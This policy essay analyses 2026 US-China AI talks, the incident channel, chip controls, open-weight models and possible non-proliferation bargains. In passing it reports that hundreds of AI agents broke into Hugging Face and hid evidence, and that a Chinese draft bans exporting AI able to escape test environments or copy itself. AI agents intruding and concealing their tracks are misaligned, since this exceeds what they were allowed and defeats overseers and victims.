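Little further cooperation followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In a CNBC interview, Bessent announced a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. According to the Greek news site Insider, he said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and he doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

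The Chinese announcement came five days after his interview. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Guo hoped AI would serve "the progress of human civilization". He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

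China's silence about the scope of the talks is weak evidence of disagreement. Governments often don't state the scope of talks until they have settled an agenda, and a Chinese spokesman was not going to endorse a dialogue that its American sponsor attributed to American superiority. A better test was whether China would name the subject once the talks had begun.

### September: AI joins the trade talks

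According to Xinhua, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry on 7 September about rumours of a US-China dialogue on AI within weeks, and spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in touch on AI. Nine days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that the US would discuss shared AI risks at talks that weekend.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. They discussed trade and AI, and Bessent called the talks a success, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News adds that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that American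 export controls had not come up in the discussion of AI.

If Greer is right, the Chinese had set aside the complaint that Singer thinks motivated them in Geneva. They may have thought it better to raise it in the trade negotiations, which the same officials were holding that day. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested in May that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings.

Chinese accounts of the AI dialogue give little detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents it as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. On 24 September, the Commerce Ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had made progress on subjects including tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. He then said in one sentence that they had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade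 consultations, but didn't say what they had discussed (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Moving AI into the trade talks gave China a much more senior negotiator. Yang Tao ran one department of a ministry that, as the Asia Society found, cannot direct the agencies that matter. He Lifeng is a vice premier who used to head the National Development and Reform Commission, and he has a better chance of getting several ministries to act. The disadvantage is that the same negotiators now handle AI alongside soybeans and tariffs. A quarrel over trade could delay the AI talks, and either side might be tempted to offer a concession on safety in exchange for something it wants more.

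### One dialogue with two names

Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the SI Dialogue. CBS News reported that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Apart from the name, the two accounts match quite well. Xinhua says the purpose is to exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" and that the next round would be in November. According to a Hungarian summary, Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), Washington also spoke of AI's development and its possible dangers and benefits. Both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, so China has stated its agreement itself, as well as through Bessent's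 account.

The two governments did not say publicly what counts as an incident. Bessent had spoken of incidents serious enough to affect national security, while Xinhua's one sentence on the channel gives no threshold. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

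Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told VOA that he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, drew a distinction for VOA between accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, a government would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system. After a deliberate attack, it might have to reveal what its intelligence agencies knew about the attackers, or accuse the government it was talking to.

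In the summer, nearly 700 AI agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide the evidence. Whether Washington should have told Beijing depends on the channel's threshold. It should have if the channel covers any break-in by an autonomous agent in either country, as Paul Triolo thinks likely, but it probably did not have to if the channel covers only serious harm of the kind Chan describes.

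The channel could help a little to keep AI from non-state actors. If criminals stole the weights of a dangerous model, the government that found out first could warn the other, provided the two had agreed that theft counts as an incident. But the warning would come after the theft, and neither government has promised to make its companies guard their models better.

Beijing also avoided giving the dialogue too large a role. On 28 September a journalist asked Guo whether it would be enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

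### November: Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the exchange on testing models before release, he expected the two sides to share ways of keeping the technology subject to human judgement (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

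Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up the alert channel, and China had said so too. He said only that he expected the exchange on testing. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called the two countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. That remark does not commit China to any specific action.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026). In the Foreign Ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes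 no specific safety mechanism.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more specific: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech comparison of the two versions, found no limits on military systems in the Chinese ministry's account. It also asked whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

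Bessent's description is also ambiguous. He spoke first of "any" military decision, then said that AI should not carry out *major* military operations autonomously. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. If an AI system controlled such a gun, the first version would require a person to approve every burst of fire, while the second would probably let the gun fire without approval. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

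The Shenzhen understanding rests only on the account Bessent, an American official, gave in a television interview. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is compatible with Xi's public remark about human control and Beijing has not contradicted Bessent. By contrast, the two governments negotiated the 2024 nuclear statement for more than a year, and both then published it. If a Chinese officer ignored the Shenzhen understanding, Beijing could say it had never agreed to such a rule, and Washington would have no shared text to cite.

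### The round due on 27 November

In mid-November, United Daily News reported that the two governments had formally confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. As of 4 December, there seem to be no reports in the English or Chinese press that the round took place, so it is unclear whether it happened, who led it, or whether the two governments issued anything afterwards.

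The date may have been wrong. Three days before it, a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November without naming a day. On 19 November the Commerce Ministry's spokesman discussed coming meetings and mentioned one on agriculture but none on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. He was answering a question about trade, so he had no particular reason to mention AI.

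Beijing usually announces this kind of meeting quickly. The agriculture group met on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry published a description of its "candid, in-depth, and constructive exchanges" the next day (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). If an AI round had ended on 27 November, Beijing would probably have published a similar description within a week. The round therefore looks more likely to have been postponed than to have succeeded without an announcement, especially as Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. The two sides might still have met in secret, since both governments might prefer not to disclose a discussion of which AI failures would alarm them.

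### Has China accepted non-proliferation as a subject?

China does not appear to have agreed to discuss AI non-proliferation in any official text about these talks. The table compares what each government has said publicly about the main subjects, from Geneva to Shenzhen. A "no" means the subject is missing from the statements described above, though officials may have discussed it in private.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
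|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes, 2024 | Yes, 2024 |
| Regular talks on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, September 2026 | Yes, September 2026 |
| A channel for AI incidents | Yes, for national security incidents | Yes, with no stated threshold |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Yes, Bessent in May 2026 | No |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Expected, Bessent in November 2026 | No |
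| Humans in major military operations | Yes, Bessent in November 2026 | No, only human control of AI in general |
| The UN as the main channel for AI governance | No | Yes |
| Limits on which models either country may build | No | No |

Bessent publicised an understanding on military AI that neither government had written down, so he would probably also have announced a formal Chinese agreement to keep models from terrorists. A longer Chinese list of outcomes might still mention non-proliferation.

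Chinese diplomats do use the word "non-proliferation" when discussing nuclear weapons. On 25 November, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement agreeing to hold consultations on arms control, disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation. A separate passage supported international cooperation on AI and the governance of military AI, according to United Daily News. Bessent said that in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also discussed how to curb the spread of nuclear weapons, Minval reported. A report that "non-proliferation" came up at a summit may therefore refer to nuclear weapons rather than AI.

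China's position at the UN suggests one reason to keep the subjects apart. Fu Cong, its ambassador there, told a Security Council debate on new technology that governments should protect every country's right to use technology peacefully and avoid technological barriers (Elbalad). The NPT ties a similar right to a promise, but Fu did not say what a country should give up in return.

Beijing does not necessarily oppose denying dangerous models to non-state actors. Its diplomats have asked for cooperation against terrorist misuse of AI since 2023. They could accept most of Bessent's protocol without calling it non-proliferation, but they have not yet done so in an agreement with the United States.

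The official results are much closer to what policy experts such as Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao requested than to the red lines that Andrew Yao signed. The policy experts wanted the governments to have a way to contact each other after an incident, and officials have agreed to create one. If Bessent gets his exchange on testing, another of their requests will be met. Americans trying to predict Beijing's next step would have done better to listen to the cautious experts than to the alarmed scientists. That doesn't prove the experts had any influence, because they mostly asked for things that required little of China and that officials might have chosen anyway.

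### The limits Washington set

The lack of a treaty also reflects American policy. China has spent years asking for global rules under the UN, but at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He also called for care, saying the technology had "some bad elements".

Bessent did not offer mutual restraint either. In his interview after the summit, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, United Daily News reported, citing Reuters. That same week, his government tightened its limits on China's access to chips. A Chinese official reading both announcements could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted information about China's AI accidents while also wanting to limit how much AI China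 had.

Even a modest agreement can stall on the American side. The American and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries already had working groups and years of practice with such rules, whereas on AI the two governments are still deciding what to report to each other.

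## Chips, open models and the unequal terms of non-proliferation

Any agreement to stop a technology from spreading leaves somebody without it. For more than twenty years, China sided with the countries that complained about the terms of the best-known agreement of this kind, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### How China came to accept the nuclear bargain

Under the NPT, a member counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons. India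 first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify, and has never joined the treaty.

China qualified from the beginning, because it tested its first bomb in October 1964. But it denounced the treaty as a scheme by Washington and Moscow to protect their monopoly. In 1965 its foreign minister, Chen Yi, had said he hoped African and Asian countries would build their own atom bombs.

China softened its position on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in stages. In January 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang told his hosts at the White House that China still considered the treaty discriminatory but did not encourage proliferation. American officials suspected that China was helping Pakistan build a nuclear bomb. China joined the NPT in March 1992.

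Historians give several reasons for the change. China was isolated after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and wanted to look responsible. France announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. China also wanted foreign nuclear technology for its power stations. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), credits American pressure and incentives with much of China's wider turn towards non-proliferation. These explanations are compatible, and none depends on a change in the treaty's terms for China, which were the same in 1992 as in 1968.

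Under the treaty's terms, China was one of the nuclear haves for 24 years before it joined. That status was probably necessary, since Beijing would hardly have given up its bomb to become a member, but it wasn't enough. An American offer of a place among the AI haves may likewise not be enough on its own to persuade China to accept AI non-proliferation.

Negotiators would also struggle to decide who the haves are. It is clear whether a country has exploded a nuclear bomb, but people argue constantly about which AI model is best. A cut-off date would favour whoever was ahead that day. If negotiators had set the threshold at the hacking abilities that Anthropic's Mythos showed in the spring of 2026, the United States might have been the only country to qualify.

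### China's doctrine of peaceful use

AI Safety in China reports that the Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control called on countries to "mitigate proliferation risks" associated with AI. The phrase appears alongside demands for human control over weapons and for reliable military systems, and does not specify what should not spread or to whom. The white paper also warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals, but did not discuss AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber dangers.

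Chinese has two common expressions for non-proliferation. *Bu kuosan*, "not spreading", is in the Chinese name of the NPT. *Fang kuosan*, "preventing spread", is in the title of the white paper and in China's export control notices. In one such notice, in June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list, citing international obligations "such as nonproliferation" (MOFCOM (2026)). Although the notice was not about AI, it shows that Beijing accepts non-proliferation as a reason to restrict another state's access to technology, at least when the technology is Chinese.

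Chinese experts who support AI non-proliferation tend to apply it to specific dangers. The scientists who signed the London statement used *kuosan* (proliferation) for cyberattack and biological capabilities. A November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, co-led by Yi Zeng, proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and missile fields, with the UN at the centre of the system. The Cyberspace Administration, which clears Chinese models for public release, organises the conference. But according to AI Safety in China, the official summaries of the main sessions did not address AI safety, so the proposal probably reflects the experts' views more than the regulator's. The objections are mostly about exclusion. Cai Cuihong, for example, warned against a closed club.

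China has promoted the right to technology for years. In 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology that objected to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and many of its allies opposed the resolution. When Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* describes the proposal as part of China's campaign for equal access for the Global South.

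The organisation has since opened in Shanghai. Xiao writes that some in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The chair's statement at the 2026 World AI Conference called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals.

Beijing has said much less about what a state should promise in return for access to AI. Under the NPT, a country that wants nuclear fuel accepts inspectors, and the Shanghai organisation could attach similar conditions to the AI help it provides. That would make a regime of haves and have-nots look less like an American invention, though China would have to persuade members who joined for equal access to accept the conditions.

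### Chips and a regime that China never signed

Many Chinese experts think that the United States has already divided the world into haves and have-nots. Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which left close allies mostly free to buy, limited how much most other countries could buy, and kept the strictest controls on rivals such as China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rules would keep the technology from adversaries while "we continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries", as quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). An NPT supporter could have made much the same argument about nuclear power, but the countries whose chip purchases were limited had not agreed to the limits.

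The Trump administration never enforced that system, but on 16 November 2026 it introduced its own. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such companies. Exporters must find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers.

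The limit equals the peak computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common threshold for the largest training runs. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for modest projects, but not enough to train a leading model in a useful amount of time.

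Companies also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American firms. The stated purpose is to stop diversion to China. Still, a non-proliferation regime of haves and have-nots would ask countries like these to give something up, and they now face restrictions without having negotiated any benefits.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power was due to come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called a new US rule curbing the country's access to AI chips "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US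 rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

The US Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, under Scott Bessent, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Bessent sitting beside Trump at the meeting with Xi in Shenzhen three days after the announcement. The department that talks to Chinese officials about keeping models from terrorists is therefore also restricting Chinese companies' access to chips.

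The controls differ from the NPT in that China never consented to them and gets nothing in return. A closer parallel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test to restrict certain exports. China joined in 2004, so it is evidently willing to accept such a group when it is one of the suppliers.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said in 2025 that he could hardly imagine Beijing cooperating closely on AI governance while it faced American hardware restrictions. "Logically, that just doesn't make sense," he told The Star. He was partly wrong, because China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel in 2026 with the restrictions still in force. But neither is close cooperation or requires much of China. His prediction is still plausible for an agreement that would require Chinese companies to give something up.

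Sun's complaint is common in unofficial talks. In 2024 a participant wrote in Geopolitechs that most Chinese experts were more concerned with their country's right to develop AI and how far American export controls would go than with the extreme risks Americans asked about.

### The American case, and chips for safety

The US Commerce Department says the November rule stops Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in other countries (The Standard's *US to curb China's access to AI chips*). If the existing restrictions are reasonable, so is this rule, because a ban on selling a chip to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chip in Malaysia. More broadly, Washington is concerned that China could use the computing power for military purposes. The controls have exceptions, and in January 2026 the administration approved limited sales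 to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

In a May 2026 policy memo summarised by Domino Theory, Anthropic made a safety argument for the controls. It argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release products sooner and spend less time on safety, and both governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from stricter controls, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it. A larger lead would improve safety only if American companies used the extra time for safety work, and they are also competing with each other.

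Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, replied that Anthropic had not explained how closer cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic damage. He thinks Americans make technical talks harder when they attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes.

Sebastian Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. McGuire and Scott Singer oppose such a deal, and Washington turned down a version of it in 2024.

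Trading chips for safety promises would carry risks for both sides. China could quickly abandon its promises and keep using the chips for years. If it received a million chips and then stopped testing its models, the United States could refuse to sell more but couldn't get the million back. China, meanwhile, would worry about becoming dependent on supplies that a future president could cut off.

Renting would reduce the risk to the United States. A data centre in Singapore can stop serving a Chinese customer the day an agreement collapses, and its owner can see how much computing the customer uses. Rented access is therefore the easiest concession for Washington to make in stages and withdraw if necessary. The November rule restricts it, but the licensing system would let American officials offer it again with conditions.

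According to The Business Times, the two governments already had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly, and then issued the November rule. If Beijing believes it has already traded rare earths for access to chips, it will be reluctant to offer safety commitments for the same access.

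### Why nobody can take back a published model

American chip controls deny computing power to Chinese companies and the Chinese state. They do little directly to stop terrorists, who do not train frontier models and can download open-weight ones.

Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that once a company has published a model's weights, withdrawing them would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. Users can also train a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards. Xiao Xi, a dean at China's Jilin University, warns in an academic essay that such models could make it easier for bioterrorists to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material.

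Chinese institutions have measured some of the risk themselves. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. The academy rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. Working code is only one part of a successful attack. The models are old, but anyone who downloaded them can still use them.

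Hardware costs put some limits on what a terrorist can do with a downloaded model. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A criminal group could rent the hardware, run a smaller model or accept a slow one, so these costs make misuse harder but don't prevent it.

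Chinese companies have good reasons to publish their model weights anyway. Webster explains that open releases brought DeepSeek attention, which helps a start-up find investors and staff. They also put Alibaba's Qwen models into products around the world, whose makers may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. The chip shortage is another reason. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of customers while training its next model, but people who download its weights run the model on their own machines. American chip controls have therefore probably encouraged the kind of release that makes it hardest to keep AI capabilities from non-state actors.

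Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI offered a commercial explanation at the Hong Kong forum where Sun spoke, saying that a company in second place naturally turns to open source to win users. If he is right, a Chinese company that took the lead might well stop publishing its best work.

Users elsewhere also benefit from open models. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that an Indian company that runs an open model on its own computers controls its data and costs. Open models can also help defenders. Xiao writes that a Z.ai model helped contain the OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. Restricting open models would therefore take these benefits from people who have done nothing wrong, many of them in countries whose support China wants.

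### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

In the summer of 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close enough to the leading American models to alarm Silicon Valley. Americans argued about whether Chinese companies had achieved this by distilling American models. Xiao reports that after Bessent threatened sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

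The dispute had been building since March, when Anthropic added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. After a developer discovered the code, Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool from 10 July. Anthropic said that it had meant to prevent distillation, a way of copying its models, and would remove the code, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. China's national vulnerability database also listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's software.

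Whether distillation helps non-state actors get dangerous AI depends mainly on what the copier does with the resulting model. Suppose Moonshot copied a dangerous ability from an American model. If it published the weights, terrorists could get the ability despite the American company's safeguards. If it kept the weights secure and screened its users, terrorists would be no closer to the ability, although the American company would have lost valuable intellectual property. Sanctions on copying would punish Moonshot whether or not terrorists had gained anything.

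The United States has also restricted models more directly. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports. Washington lifted the controls on Fable a few weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still available only to certain trusted American organisations.

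### Signs that Beijing is limiting its strongest models

Beijing has begun to consider restrictions of its own. In the month before that report, the Commerce Ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to people familiar with the talks, officials discussed both closed and more open models. They were also deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against China.

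In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The government would bar the public release of the most sensitive frontier models or restrict them to domestic use. The experts did not speak for the government, but a journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary of their discussion.

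On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft could cover a large model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on some recognised measure. A company would need a licence to export such a model's weights or source code.

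No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used only about a fifth of that much computing. Four of the models, including Kimi K3, had at least two trillion parameters. The ranking test is much vaguer, because a model could qualify on popularity or training efficiency as well as ability.

The ministries also proposed outright bans on exporting some technologies, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from a restricted test environment or copying itself (Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). A Chinese ban on exporting such models would deny them to non-state groups, but also to foreign states and companies.

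Chinese accounts of the official talks do not mention keeping models from non-state actors, but China's Commerce Ministry has publicly defended restrictions on models for that purpose. A spokesperson made an argument that Bessent could have made, saying that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

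The draft is less suited to stopping terrorists than the spokesperson suggested. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and several features fit that reading.

- Technology that is already public is exempt, so companies have an incentive to publish new models before the rule takes effect.
- Exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the key question is whether these would be mere paperwork or a new way for Beijing to control open models.
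- Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, which protects the weights but doesn't stop a terrorist from asking questions.
- The published descriptions of the AI categories do not include help with biological weapons. A model that could design a pathogen would come under the draft only if it was also very large, highly ranked, or covered for some other reason.

Companies have had to register exports of all 40 technologies since the day of the announcement, while the ministries consider the final rule. The registration form covers exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. If so, officials would know more about what companies publish before deciding what to restrict. The consultation was due to end on 15 November.

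Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change Beijing's mind about open models than fear of dissidents, who already face heavy surveillance. Cyber threats had evidently not changed its mind by August. British and American government testers had recently found that leading Chinese models were well behind in offensive cyber ability, so officials may have thought they still had time. Xi's praise of open source in July does not rule out later limits, since he was repeating a phrase from a 2017 government plan and also asked for safeguards.

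### Two bargains on non-state denial

Bessent has said the official dialogue could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Two versions of such an agreement show how much depends on open models.

Under an exemption bargain, developers could still publish the weights of any model they liked, but both governments would require them to guard the weights of unpublished models and screen people who use dangerous abilities online. The governments would also warn each other about thefts.

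A threshold bargain would add one rule barring anyone in either country from publishing the weights of a model that failed an agreed test of whether it could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Governments could still own such models, and companies could sell supervised access to them.

| Who | Exemption bargain | Threshold bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Keeps the influence that open models bring, but attackers can use them against China | Gains protection from attackers, but must overrule its own companies |
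| Chinese AI companies | Pay for better security and remain free to publish | Cannot publish their most dangerous models and need chips to host them |
| US government | Gets better security at Chinese laboratories, but no control over open models | Closes the biggest gap, but must bind American companies too |
| Leading American AI companies | Change little | Face less free competition, but cannot publish dangerous models either |
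| Developing countries | Keep access to all open models | Keep safer open models and depend on foreign companies for the rest |
| Terrorists and criminals | Wait for an open model with the ability they want | Must steal weights, trick a hosted model or find a publisher elsewhere |

Beijing could accept the exemption bargain fairly easily, since it requires little more than Chinese companies would want for their own protection. The bargain would also have some benefit. The News International puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so if an American company keeps a dangerous new model secure, terrorists might have to wait about that long for an open Chinese model with the same abilities.

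During that seven-month delay, software companies with early access to the American model could find and fix many of the weaknesses that hackers would exploit, but vaccine developers could do much less about a pathogen that nobody has designed yet. An exemption bargain therefore makes reasonable sense for cyberattacks but would leave the problem of a pathogen-design model almost unsolved.

The threshold bargain deals with pathogens much better. It also avoids the division in the NPT, because the same test applies to a model from Shanghai or San Francisco. But it would hurt Chinese companies more. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so a ban on publishing them would change little, while Moonshot and DeepSeek would lose their main way of reaching foreign customers.

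Those companies could sell access instead, if they had enough chips to serve everyone who now runs the models independently. American controls limit how many chips they can buy or rent, so an agreement about terrorists would reopen the dispute over chips. Washington could offer licences for rented computing power that Chinese companies would use only to serve models they had agreed not to publish. This would be a much smaller trade than Mallaby's and easier to reverse. American officials would still object that a company could use the same chips for training, and someone would have to check that it did not.

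The United States would also have to change its own rules. The November regulation removed an earlier American licensing requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That requirement had never covered published weights, and its removal came in the same autumn that China proposed to license exports of model weights. Beijing could reasonably refuse to ban Moonshot from publishing a model while an American company remained free to publish a similar one.

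The two governments would need a test they both trusted, and the exchange on testing that Bessent expects could help them develop one. China could put much of the threshold bargain into its own law by adding a biological test to the October draft and refusing automatic licences to models that fail. It would also have to stop companies from publishing such models inside China, where criminals could download them too. Beijing might find this easier than signing a treaty, since it would be regulating Chinese companies for reasons it has already given.

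China has more bargaining power over open models than over chips. Transpacifica estimates that Chinese laboratories supply nearly all of the world's up-to-date open models, so Washington cannot keep such models from terrorists without Beijing's help. For the same reason, an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the problem at first. Later, a French or Indian company might train a model that failed the test and want to release it. China and the United States would then have to press the company not to release it while keeping similar models themselves, which is close to the arrangement that China denounced for more than twenty years.
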